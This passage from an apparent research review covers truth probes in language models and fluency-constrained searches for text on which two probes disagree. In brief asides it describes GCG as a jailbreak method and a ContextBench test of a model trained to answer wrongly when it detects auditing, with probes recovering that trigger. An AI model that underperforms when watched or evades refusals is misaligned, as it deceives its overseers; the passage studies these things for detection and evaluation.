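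In the city statements, T × P is +1 whenever the city lies in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that uses only the reversing direction therefore measures whether the city and country match. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 the two were about equal, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more.

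Suppose two candidate probes are trained on affirmative statements, one with q = 0 and the other with g = 0. They agree on all the training data but give opposite answers to every negated statement about cities. These disagreements are real, because one probe tracks truth and the other tracks whether a city and a country belong together. Anyone who knows which country the city is in can label the statement.

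Researchers have explained this failure in different ways. Haller and colleagues found that refitted probes work as well on negated statements as on the originals, and concluded that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not the representations. Their result shows that the information is present, but it doesn't prove that the model represents truth the same way in both kinds of sentence. A probe fitted only to negated statements could detect whether the names in a statement belong together and reverse the sign.

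Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model. They fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements on six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. For Llama 3.1 8B they probed layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so the choice of layer may explain its failures on two topics. Both explanations can be correct, because a more capable model may separate truth from the reversing feature more cleanly or earlier.

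### One truth direction or many

If a model represented truth along a single direction for all subjects, a probe that found that direction would work on any text with a truth value. Researchers disagree about how close models come to having such a direction.

Azizian and colleagues present the strongest case for separate directions. Besides finding low cosines between their probes, they trained probes on seven sets of questions with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and these probes used almost entirely different entries of the activation. Most pairs overlapped by less than 15%, compared with more than 30% for two sets of general-knowledge questions. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it. Neither the best weighted sum of the six separate probes nor a more complex probe that sent different inputs to different small networks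 closed the gap.

Bao and colleagues found much more sharing across statement types and tasks. Their probes, fitted only to simple factual statements, had an AUC above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or" and also carried over to question answering. On MMLU they had a higher AUC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bao and colleagues also used one probe to filter the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with about 55% of all the answers, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. When they gave the model random weights and repeated the probe training on one set of statements, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, so simple probes can't create a truth direction where the model has none.

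Ying and colleagues report that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. They wrote or adapted fluent statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. The probes failed, with AUCs of about 0.55, on two sets that involve lying, although this text was also fluent. In one set, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pose as a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would have had an AUC near 0 on this second set, so 0.55 suggests that the probes detected very little of either truth or honesty.

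Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets, and it did well on each of them. They take this as evidence that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on a single set may miss it. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. But it did about as well as a simple sum of those probes, which they take as evidence that the directions are separate.

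A joint probe's success on the sets it was trained on fits both a shared truth direction and separate ones. If each kind of text varies only along its own truth direction, a sum of all the directions classifies each kind correctly, even when the directions have nothing in common. Testing a probe on a kind of text left out of training gives better evidence. Such tests favour a shared direction for Ying and colleagues' five types of statement, and separate directions for Azizian and colleagues' maths and biology questions. But each study has a weakness. A language model wrote most of Ying and colleagues' statements, so the types may share features of style unrelated to truth. Azizian and colleagues labelled whether the model's own answer was correct, which differs from whether a statement the model reads is true.

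Poulis and colleagues tested probes only on statements the model reads and still found limits to how well they generalize. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" carried over to simple facts about cities with a mean AUC of 0.96, which is good evidence that the two kinds of statement share a truth direction. But probes fitted to simple facts did much worse when the statement required counting how many of several cities lie in a country. The number of steps needed to check a statement can thus make a probe fail even when the subject stays the same. Two probes that rely on general and specific truth directions in different proportions can agree on simple statements but disagree on harder ones.

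### Consistent errors and noise

Truth probes give noise on some fluent text and perfectly consistent errors on other fluent text. Comparing a probe trained on other text with one refitted to the text in question shows which is happening. Poulis and colleagues found several combinations of results for the two probes with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text | AUC of a probe carried over | AUC of a refitted probe |
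|---|---|---|
| Negated statements about cities, layers 4 to 10 | near 0 (from affirmative statements) | high |
| Counting over five cities, layer 25 | 0.57 (from counting over two cities) | 0.82 |
| Sums with three operations, layer 25, after a question asking whether they are correct | below 0.65 (from sums with two operations) | 0.59 |

An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, so a probe that gets negated statements backwards is still tracking a consistent signal. In the second row, the model represents the truth of the statement, but the carried-over probe hardly detects it. In the third row, even the refitted probe detects very little, and the activations for true and false sums overlap, although each sum is ordinary and has a correct answer.

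When the difference between true and false statements has disappeared, splits still occur. Suppose that both probes' scores follow Gaussian distributions centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. The probes then give opposite answers on a share of inputs equal to

arccos(ρ)/π

which is 14% for ρ = 0.9 and a third for ρ = 0.5. The scores have no connection with the correct answers, so each probe is right on about half of these splits. Trusted labels will favour one probe on some inputs and the other on the rest, whichever of the two tracks truth on ordinary text. On negated statements about cities, by contrast, the labels will favour the truth probe every time.

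Noise can also look consistent, because strange text may shift all of a probe's scores together. If translation into French raised every score of probe A by 5, A would classify nearly every statement as true, but its AUC would stay the same. Such shifts may partly explain why Azizian and colleagues' probes, trained on six tasks and used on the seventh without adjustment, accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and in some cases more than 69%. If probe B were unaffected, A and B would disagree on most of the false French statements and few of the true ones, and B would match the labels more often even if A ranked French statements by truth just as well.

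When two probes disagree on an unusual sentence, a researcher can't tell from the sentence's correct label whether the disagreement is informative. A probe that misreads negation will make the same error on other negated sentences, whereas a probe that reads a collapsed representation will be right about as often as it is wrong. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs more inputs that vary the suspected concept and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

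## Keeping the searched text natural

Haller and colleagues found that truth probes tend to get worse as text becomes more surprising to a model, so a search for splits has to stay close to text that people might write. The most common way to do this is to add a fluency penalty to the search objective, which lowers the score of high-perplexity text.

### The objective

Suppose a researcher wants a text t that probe A calls true and probe B calls false. The search maximises

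objective(t) = [score_A(t) − score_B(t)] − λ × CE(t)

where CE(t) is the text's mean cross-entropy per token, the natural logarithm of its perplexity. The number λ works as an exchange rate, since the search accepts one more unit of cross-entropy only if the gap grows by at least λ. Swapping the two probes gives the objective for splits in the other direction.

In the Great Wall example, the gap was 3.9 for the sentence and 8.0 for the token string. Suppose the sentence has a cross-entropy of 3.5 and the string 9.5. With λ = 0.5, the objective is 2.15 for the sentence and 3.25 for the string, so the search still returns the string. With λ = 1, the objective is 0.4 for the sentence and −1.5 for the string, so the search prefers the sentence. The two objectives are equal at λ = 4.1/6, or about 0.68.

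The right λ depends on the scale of the probes. Multiplying all the numbers in both probes by ten leaves their answers the same but makes the gap ten times as large, so the same λ has a tenth of the effect. Dividing the gap by s, its standard deviation on ordinary text, removes this dependence. The gap can also be large when the probes agree. For example, scores of +9 and +4 differ by 5, but both mean "true". Replacing the gap with the smaller of score_A and −score_B solves this, because that number is positive only when the probes give opposite answers.

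For linear probes, searching for a large gap is the same as searching for text that activates strongly along the difference direction. For years, interpretability researchers have searched for text that strongly activates a given neuron or direction, mostly to learn what it responds to. Nearly all the evidence on fluency penalties comes from their work.

### Searching over tokens

Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't adjust it in small steps as it could adjust the pixels of an image. One workaround is to optimise the input vectors that represent the tokens, then replace each vector with the nearest real token. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports trying this on a probe that estimates the chance that an AI agent cheated at its task. The result was close to gibberish, and the high score disappeared when real tokens replaced the optimised vectors. Searching over tokens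 directly worked much better. In a short sequence built to score low, swapping a single token raised the estimate from 0.003 to 0.877.

Most such searches build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chatbots produce content they would normally refuse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token text has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient of the objective to estimate the effect of every swap, runs the model on a sample of the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. It does not favour readable text, so its results usually mix languages, punctuation and word fragments.

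### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A researcher rarely knows in advance which λ will give readable text that still has a strong effect. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched with many values at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends GCG to a population of eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. They tested it with 12-token prompts on Pythia-12B, an open model.

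EPO starts from random tokens. At each step it makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, and measures the effect and the cross-entropy of all 256 variants. For each of the eight values of λ, it keeps the variant with the highest objective. Every 30 steps it keeps only one prompt and rebuilds the population from it, because the search otherwise tends to get stuck. The search runs for 300 steps, which take about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and produces a frontier, meaning a set of prompts none of which is worse than another on both effect and fluency.

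To decide which prompts counted as ordinary, Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The mean was 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40) and the standard deviation was 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so they treated prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as ordinary. This threshold applies only to short texts. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict, so the average cross-entropy falls as a text gets longer.

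In one test, they searched for prompts that would make the model predict "dog" as the next token, excluding prompts that contained the word. They measured success by taking the logit for "dog" (the model's raw score for that token) and subtracting the highest logit among the other tokens. A positive difference means that "dog" is the model's top prediction.

| Perplexity | Mean cross-entropy | Logit gap | Prompt |
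|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.3 | −1.58 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 94 | 4.5 | 1.13 | animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your |
| 208 | 5.3 | 3.24 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 341 | 5.8 | 3.59 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| 6,718 | 8.8 | 4.57 | "canine not running", then code symbols and stray words |
| 18,840 | 9.8 | 4.62 | "canine reading", then word fragments and symbols |

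The logit gap rises with perplexity, but by less and less. Going from a perplexity of 341 to 6,718 adds 0.98 to the logit gap and 2.98 to the cross-entropy, or 0.33 per unit of cross-entropy, so the less fluent prompt would score higher only if λ were below 0.33. A search for splits with a small λ would likewise give up fluency for a larger split.

All four prompts below the threshold of 6 count as ordinary, but none of them states anything that could be true or false. This isn't surprising, because the Pile includes code and web pages, and a 12-token excerpt usually begins and ends mid-sentence. A researcher who needs statements could set the threshold using complete statements of about the same length.

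The outcome also depends heavily on the random start. Across 60 runs on one neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single run that finds no fluent prompt on which the probes disagree is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### ContextBench and ADAPT

Later work kept the objective and changed how the search uses it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 test tasks for methods of this kind. In 205 of them, the target is a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a latent, should respond to one recognisable pattern, such as references to celebrities.

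Graham and colleagues counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. The lower limit matters because text that repeats one word is very predictable, so a strong fluency penalty can push the search toward repetition.

They also found that EPO gets stuck because it changes one token at a time, while moving from one fluent sentence to another often requires several changes at once. They tried two remedies. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 steps. In the other, LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, rewrites part of each prompt every 15 steps. The search keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation unchanged, along with a random quarter of the rest, and LLaDA replaces the others. The LLaDA version produced a stronger activation than plain EPO on 60% of the latents and a weaker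 one on 37%.

But in a search for inputs where two probes disagree, gap-filling could hide the cause of an artifact. If one odd token causes the disagreement, the method will keep that token and write fluent text around it.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, argued that the search itself was the main weakness. They found that the gradient is a poor guide to good swaps. Swaps that improved the result were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements did tend to rank high. ADAPT therefore picks about half of its swaps from the model's own predictions, and starts from several groups of prompts that it builds up token by token. Its search objective is

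objective(t) = activation(t) − λ(step) × max(0, CE(t) − τ)

where τ is a threshold below which text pays no penalty. With τ = 6 and λ = 3, a text with a cross-entropy of 5 pays nothing and one with a cross-entropy of 8 pays 6. The weight λ(step) follows an S-shaped curve, starting near zero and rising to a maximum, so the search can explore freely before it has to produce readable text. Cardoso and colleagues had found that a constant penalty lowered the activations GCG reached, and more so the larger the penalty. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the latents and a higher one than EPO on 79%.

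### Penalty or ceiling

With a soft penalty, a large enough gap outweighs any improbability in the string, and the gap can be very large in directions that ordinary text barely uses. A hard ceiling on cross-entropy prevents this, but it treats a text just below the ceiling the same as the most natural sentence. Using EPO's frontier to see which texts are available, and a ceiling to decide which ones go to an annotator, combines the advantages of both.

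Even with a ceiling, the search can still exploit errors in the model that measures fluency. The best evidence is *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022), which compared how well nine language models predicted people's choices between two sentences. The 100 participants chose the sentence they would be more likely to come across. The models did not differ significantly on random pairs of sentences from Reddit, but many significant differences appeared on pairs chosen because two models disagreed about them.

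They then changed words in natural sentences to make them less probable under one model, with the constraint that the other model had to rate each new sentence at least as probable as the original. The new sentences separated the models even better than the natural ones had. But people mostly preferred the original to the new sentence made from it, even when the constraint came from GPT-2 or another strong model.

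One of these sentences was "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope". GPT-2 gave it a log probability of −40 and gave its pair, "You can reach his stories on an instant", −65. RoBERTa, another language model, gave the first −91 and the second −60, and all ten people who saw the pair agreed with RoBERTa's ranking. Researchers can catch such sentences by scoring the final texts with a model that was not used in the search.

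Golan and colleagues could legitimately test language models on garbled sentences, because a language model assigns a probability to any string of words and people can judge how likely they are to encounter it. Garbled sentences are less suitable for testing truth probes, because they often have no correct label. Golan and colleagues suggest extending their method to classifiers by using a language model to keep the search within one kind of text, but they expect this to be difficult, based on their own results.

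### Which model should measure fluency

The simplest model to use for scoring how natural the text is is the one whose activations the probes read. It processes the text anyway, and text it assigns low probability is more likely to produce unusual activations. But the search can then exploit that model's mistakes through both the probes and the penalty. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B for both purposes, but found that larger scoring models gave prompts that were easier for people to understand. A separate scoring model must split text into the same tokens as the probed model for the gradient to work, but a model that only checks the finished texts doesn't have to.

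A ceiling that suits one model may not suit another. Calculating perplexity involves dividing log probabilities by the number of tokens. Golan and colleagues avoided this step because the result would have depended strongly on how each model splits words. That dependence is one reason not to compare ContextBench's upper limit of 9 directly with EPO's threshold of 6. A researcher who changes the scoring model should measure the same reference texts again and set a new ceiling.

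### Fixed templates

The researcher can also write the sentence pattern and let the search choose only the words that fill it, as in "The city of ___ is in ___". Every result is then grammatical, and the researcher can look up the correct label in a table of cities and countries.

A researcher who already suspects what the two probes track can write a template that makes those concepts disagree. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a design in which the prescribed answer is always true in trials with an ally and always false in trials with a rival. On ally trials, a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer have identical labels, so training on any number of these trials gives the same probe for both. On rival trials the labels are exact opposites, so a probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. A probe that ranks well by one concept therefore ranks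 badly by the other.

However, a template can only reveal differences its author has thought of. Someone who uses only affirmative sentences about cities won't discover that one of the probes gets negation backwards.

### Restricting the search to existing text

Searching a corpus for texts on which the probes disagree avoids optimised gibberish altogether. It can also be faster when there are many probes to compare. Eight probes form 28 pairs, and running EPO for 200 seconds on each pair would take about an hour and a half. One pass over a corpus gives the gaps for all 28 pairs, because the probes all use the same activations.

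Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's optimised prompts with corpus text on 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, looking for the texts that moved the activation furthest along each direction. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts moved the activations further than the best texts from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When EPO's prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus texts did slightly better. The corpus texts had no such limit, which favoured them a little, but EPO's advantage on these directions clearly depended on unusual text.

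When a direction encodes something, optimisation can activate it more strongly than corpus text does, even if the optimised text stays ordinary. On a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than corpus texts did at a cross-entropy of 4. In ContextBench, EPO beat the strongest corpus examples on about 95% of the latents, although the looser cross-entropy limit of 9 may account for some of that. A difference direction can resemble either a direction that encodes something or a random one. If it comes mostly from leftover random weights, it is more like a random direction, and optimising will add mainly artifacts to what a corpus already offers.

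A corpus also misses rare inputs. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to find that the same neuron responded strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which they would otherwise have needed a very large corpus to find. The corpus is still the better choice for a first round of trusted labels, because people can read what it returns. Optimised text is more useful later, if the corpus yields too few splits.

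### Does fluency bring meaning?

Fluent text may not be meaningful, but there is good evidence that the penalty makes text fluent. Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 sentences from 0 to 5, and the ratings closely matched the ranking by cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). The sample covered a wide range because it combined GPT-4o's sentences with heavily optimised ones, so the match may be looser among borderline texts near a cross-entropy ceiling.

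Cardoso and colleagues tested meaning more directly. For each of 60 latents, they made one prompt with GCG, one with GCG plus a constant penalty of λ = 1.0, and one with ADAPT. Three raters, one of them an author, scored from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the pattern that the latent responds to. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65, just under the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggested as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

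Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the clarity ratings. Prompts that produced stronger activations tended to be rated clearer. For GCG without the penalty, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and prompts that produced a stronger activation than any corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable. Raters found ADAPT's prompts clearer than those of both GCG versions. ADAPT has a fluency penalty too, but it also differs from GCG in its starting prompts and in how it chooses swaps, so we can't tell from this study which of these helped.

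This study doesn't show that a search for splits can ignore fluency and push for the largest gap. Its targets were latents of a sparse autoencoder, and Cardoso and colleagues selected only latents for which they could look up typical examples. If a latent responds to text about magnets, a prompt that activates it strongly probably mentions magnets, and raters who have read a description of the latent will recognise the topic even among gibberish.

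A difference direction may not encode anything, since much of it can consist of weights that training never changed. Such a direction has no pattern to recover, so there is no reason to expect a stronger activation to produce a clearer text. Even when the direction does encode something, such as the difference between truth and common belief, the text still has to make a claim that an annotator can label true or false. "Moon wall visible naked eye" might be recognisable as a reference to the Great Wall myth, but it's not clear which label it should get.

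### What a perplexity filter gets wrong

A perplexity filter rejects some text it should keep and lets through some fluent text that has no truth value. One of EPO's prompts for a neuron in Pythia was "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." Its perplexity was 25, well below the Pile average of about 40 for texts of that length, but it expresses an opinion about an unidentified person. In ContextBench, EPO changed a sentence in a story about a hiker to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear". This is fluent and makes a claim, but no annotator can check it because the hiker is fictional.

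Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined the harder case of statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe with only two answers has to label such a statement true or false, and they found that a common type of linear probe often did so with high confidence. Invented names raise perplexity, but so do obscure real ones, as in the false statement "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador". A filter strict enough to remove the invented cities would probably also remove many real ones.

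Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a statement can be correctly labeled and still concern something the model never learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it. Two probes could disagree about that sentence without either one detecting anything about its truth. They propose a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither, together with a procedure that can give no answer when an input is too unusual to classify.

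A ceiling on cross-entropy can also reject text that people can understand. Two of EPO's prompts for the "for example" neuron contained misspellings. The prompt with "Exsample" had a cross-entropy of 3.9 and would pass a ceiling of 6. The prompt with "For exampl," had a cross-entropy of 6.9 and would fail, even though it activated the neuron more strongly and its misspelling is just as easy to read.

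This error is more likely in short texts. Suppose a 12-token statement has an average cross-entropy of 4.5 per token, and typos turn two of its tokens into four with cross-entropies of 12 each. The average rises to (10 × 4.5 + 4 × 12)/14, or about 6.6, and the statement fails. The same typos in a 40-token text with an average of 3 would raise the average to only about 3.9, and the text would pass.

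Averaging also hides gibberish in long texts. If 35 fluent tokens have a surprisal of 2.5 each and five garbage tokens at the end have a surprisal of 12 each, the average is about 3.7, the same as for an ordinary excerpt from the Pile. Probes usually read the activation at the last token, where that garbage would have the most influence. Limiting the surprisal of the few most surprising tokens, as well as the average, would catch this case but would also reject more misspelt and foreign words. No setting removes both kinds of error, so a person should read each text before labelling it and be able to answer "neither".

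### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that optimises text to make two truth probes disagree and then checks how many of the disagreements are real. The recommendations above are therefore extrapolated from work on neurons, sparse-autoencoder latents, random directions and whole language models.

The closest precedent is a small test in ContextBench. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Running EPO on the model's output recovered nothing like the trigger. They then trained linear probes to detect the trigger and ran EPO along the probes' direction. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly every case. This is encouraging because it shows that a fluency-constrained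 search along a probe's direction can find the concept the probe was trained on. But they trained the probes on examples of the trigger, and they searched along the direction of a single concept instead of the difference between two. They could also check the texts without relying on the probes, by seeing whether the model answered wrongly. In a search for disagreements between truth probes, only trusted labels can provide such a check.

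A direct test would need at least two pairs of probes. The probes in the first pair would track concepts known to differ, such as truth and common belief. Those in the second would be trained on the same labels for a broad set of statements and differ only in their random starting weights, so almost none of their splits could be real. Researchers would run the same search on both pairs at a range of perplexity ceilings, and people who didn't know which pair a text came from would mark it as true, false or neither. If limiting perplexity works, lowering the ceiling should remove most of the splits from the second pair while leaving many in the first.

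## Checking whether the activations are ordinary

A perplexity limit constrains only the text, and even fluent text can produce an activation unlike those on which the probes are reliable. A researcher can therefore compare each split input's activation with activations from ordinary text before using a trusted label on it. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work and end with one that compares activations only along the difference direction. This last check catches artifacts that the others tend to miss.

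### The reference set

Every check needs a reference set of activations from ordinary text to show how much natural activations vary. The reference activations should match the split input's in layer, token position and template.

The layer matters because an activation vector's norm (its length) generally grows from one layer to the next. Position matters because the first token can have a massive norm, particularly in Llama models. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that its method for detecting when a robot-control model is about to fail worked better when it computed distances separately for each token position. The template matters because the words around a statement also change its activation. If every reference statement ends with a full stop and the searched text ends with a word, the checks may detect little more than the missing full stop.

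The reference set should be as varied in content as possible. A researcher could put several thousand sentences from a broad corpus into the same template. The statements used to train the probes are not varied enough to be the whole reference set, as the Great Wall example showed.

### Norms and cosines

The simplest check compares the split input's activation h with a reference activation r:

norm ratio = ‖h‖ / ‖r‖

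cosine = h·r / (‖h‖ × ‖r‖)

where ‖h‖ is the norm of h. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used such a check on activations that they had edited. They studied how models state their confidence in an answer, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and wanted to rule out that their edits had simply disrupted the model. To measure natural variation, they compared pairs of activations across 3,000 trials at the same layer and token position. At the newline after the answer, the 5th to 95th percentiles ran from 0.998 to 1.000 for the cosine and from 0.90 to 1.10 for the norm ratio. They then compared each edited activation with its original.

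They concluded that all their edits stayed within natural variation. But in their own table, the stronger of the two edits that added a confidence direction to the activation had cosines between 0.992 and 0.995, below the natural range. When cosines are this close to 1, a small drop can double the angle: a cosine of 0.998 is an angle of 3.6°, and a cosine of 0.992 is an angle of 7.3°.

Another edit replaced the activation with the average over 100 other trials. It passed the check, with a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.995, although Kumaran and colleagues describe this average as uninformative. The check can't detect the lost information because activations at one position in a fixed template share a large component. Two of them will have a cosine of 0.998 if the parts in which they differ are about 4.5% as long as the shared component. Norms and cosines are therefore useful for catching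 gross failures, but they barely measure the part of the activation that depends on the statement.

### Total Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance from the reference average μ leaves out the common part:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference set. The average of D² over the reference set equals the number of dimensions, whatever the distribution. With 4,096 entries, an ordinary activation is therefore about √4,096 = 64 from the average. If the data are Gaussian, the standard deviation of this distance is only about 0.7, so ordinary activations form a thin shell with almost nothing near the centre. The uninformative average from the confidence study would have a distance close to 0, which is far from ordinary. The check needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

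A fixed limit on D can give very misleading results if it ignores the number of dimensions. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. One of its tools copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the result is still natural. It computes D with the formula above and flags any value over 2, "in σ units". This limit makes sense in one dimension, where about 95% of Gaussian data lie within 2 standard deviations of the average. In ten dimensions, only about 5% have a distance below 2, and in 4,096 dimensions practically none do. Both reward models that Nadaf tested have 4,096 entries per activation, so the formula as printed would flag nearly every ordinary activation.

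The library labels a flagged copy "pernicious" if it changes the model's score by at least a tenth of the original difference between the two replies. If everything is flagged, the label depends only on effect size. The phrase "in σ units" may mean that the code rescales the distance, but the description includes no such step. Even if the code divided D by 64, 2 would be a poor limit, because ordinary activations would score 1.00 ± 0.01 and a move along a single direction would have to be about 111 standard deviations long to reach 2.

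It is safer to take the limits from the reference distances themselves. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to get round a model's safety training, sets one of its boundaries at the 0.9 quantile of the distances in its reference set. The limits should come from activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. If Σ is estimated from 10,000 Gaussian activations of 4,096 entries, those activations have an average distance of about 64, but new ones from the same source average about 83. A researcher who took the limits from the first group would reject almost all ordinary text.

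Most researchers don't have enough activations to estimate Σ well, and the usual remedies weaken the check in low-variance directions, where it matters most for truth probes. *TrajGuard* keeps only the directions of highest variance and applies shrinkage, which typically mixes Σ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark of ways to detect misleading edits to activations, keeps 200 directions and adds the squared length of whatever lies outside them, divided by the smallest variance it kept. If the smallest standard deviation among the 200 is 1 and the standard deviation along an omitted direction is 0.05, a move of 0.5 along that direction is 10 standard deviations, but this formula counts it as 0.5.

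The total distance can also miss points that lie between clusters. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, computes separate averages for safe and unsafe prompts and a shared covariance matrix, then uses the distance to the nearer average. The same approach would work for clusters of text on different topics. Each cluster would need only enough samples to estimate its average, because the covariance is estimated from all the clusters together.

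### Distance to natural neighbours

If the researcher doesn't know the clusters in advance, the distance from h to the nearest activation in the reference set can show that h lies in a gap between them. In the earlier example of two groups centred on −5 and +5, an ordinary point among a thousand usually has a neighbour within 0.01, while the nearest neighbour of a point at 0 is about 3.5 away.

The researcher has to compute the same distance for held-out ordinary activations to know what is typical. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also includes a refinement that takes the 30 nearest natural activations, finds the directions that hold 95% of their variance, and measures how far h lies from the flat surface those directions span. Thirty points span at most 29 of the 4,096 dimensions, so even an ordinary activation will lie some way off the surface, and the researcher again needs held-out activations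 to tell whether h is unusually far from it.

Neither version of the distance is well suited to finding moves along neglected directions. Such a move is short in plain distance. Rescaling every direction by its standard deviation makes the move longer, but thousands of other directions then contribute as much to the distance.

### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder uses its learned dictionary to reconstruct an activation h as

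ĥ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the dictionary's directions, f₁, f₂ and so on are their strengths (nearly all of them zero), and b is a constant vector. Its training minimises the error on natural activations, so a large error suggests that h contains something ordinary text rarely produces. One can use the relative error

error = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

and compare it with the errors on the matched reference set. The comparison is necessary because sparse autoencoders lose information on ordinary text too. If no trained autoencoder exists for the layer the probes read, training one takes 8 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to Nadaf.

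The reconstruction error has the same weakness as plain distance. If the part of an ordinary activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has length 20, adding 0.5 at right angles to it increases the length to only 20.006.

The autoencoder is more useful for showing where a gap comes from. Because the probes are linear, the gap splits exactly into

gap = f₁(d·v₁) + f₂(d·v₂) + … + d·b + d·(h − ĥ) + constant

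Nadaf uses the same decomposition, without the error term, to find which dictionary directions raise a reward model's score. For a pair of truth probes, the researcher can use the terms in f₁, f₂ and so on to identify the latents behind the disagreement, then look up the texts that activate them. If most of the gap comes from d·(h − ĥ), the latents don't account for most of it. This suggests an artifact but doesn't prove one, since the dictionary may lack a direction for the concept that separates the probes.

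### The difference direction alone

A neglected direction can hide from all of these checks because each one combines thousands of directions into a single number. The remedy is to look only at the direction along which the probes disagree:

z = (gap(h) − average gap) / s

where the average gap and its standard deviation s come from the reference set. This applies the earlier ratio c/s to an actual input. It needs only one number per reference activation and no inverse of Σ, so a few thousand activations are enough.

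Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries and follow a Gaussian distribution, and we whiten them so that every direction has a standard deviation of 1. We then move an ordinary activation 10 standard deviations along the whitened direction that determines the gap.

| Measure | Ordinary activation | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Total Mahalanobis distance | 64.0, give or take 0.7 | about 64.8 |
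| Whitened distance to a random ordinary activation | 90.5, give or take 1.0 | about 91.1 |
| Standardised score z | 0, give or take 1 | about 10 |

The total distance rises to √(4,096 + 100), or about 64.8, and roughly one ordinary activation in seven lies at least that far out. A cutoff at the 99th percentile of ordinary total distances would catch only about one in nine of these altered activations. The move would have to be about 14.6 standard deviations long for this check to catch half of them, while the standardised score catches essentially all of them when the move is 10 standard deviations long. If real activations have heavier tails, their total distances will have a standard deviation above 0.7, and the total-distance check will be even less sensitive.

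A search for splits selects inputs with a large gap, so the limit on z should allow for high values. Among a million ordinary sentences with Gaussian gaps, the highest z would be about 5, so ordinary text could reach z = 4 but not z = 10. Since the tails may not be Gaussian, it is better to count how many reference sentences have a gap at least as large as the searched input's. If there are any, the researcher can also read them and use the trusted labels on them instead of on the optimised text.

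A low z doesn't show that a split is real. On a string of unrelated tokens, two probes may disagree by an amount that is common in ordinary text, although neither score means anything there. The other checks are still useful for such inputs, but using them all rejects more ordinary activations. If each of five independent checks rejects the most extreme 5% of ordinary activations, together they reject about 23%. Setting each one to reject 1% lowers the total to about 5%.

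### Activations that pass and are still unnatural

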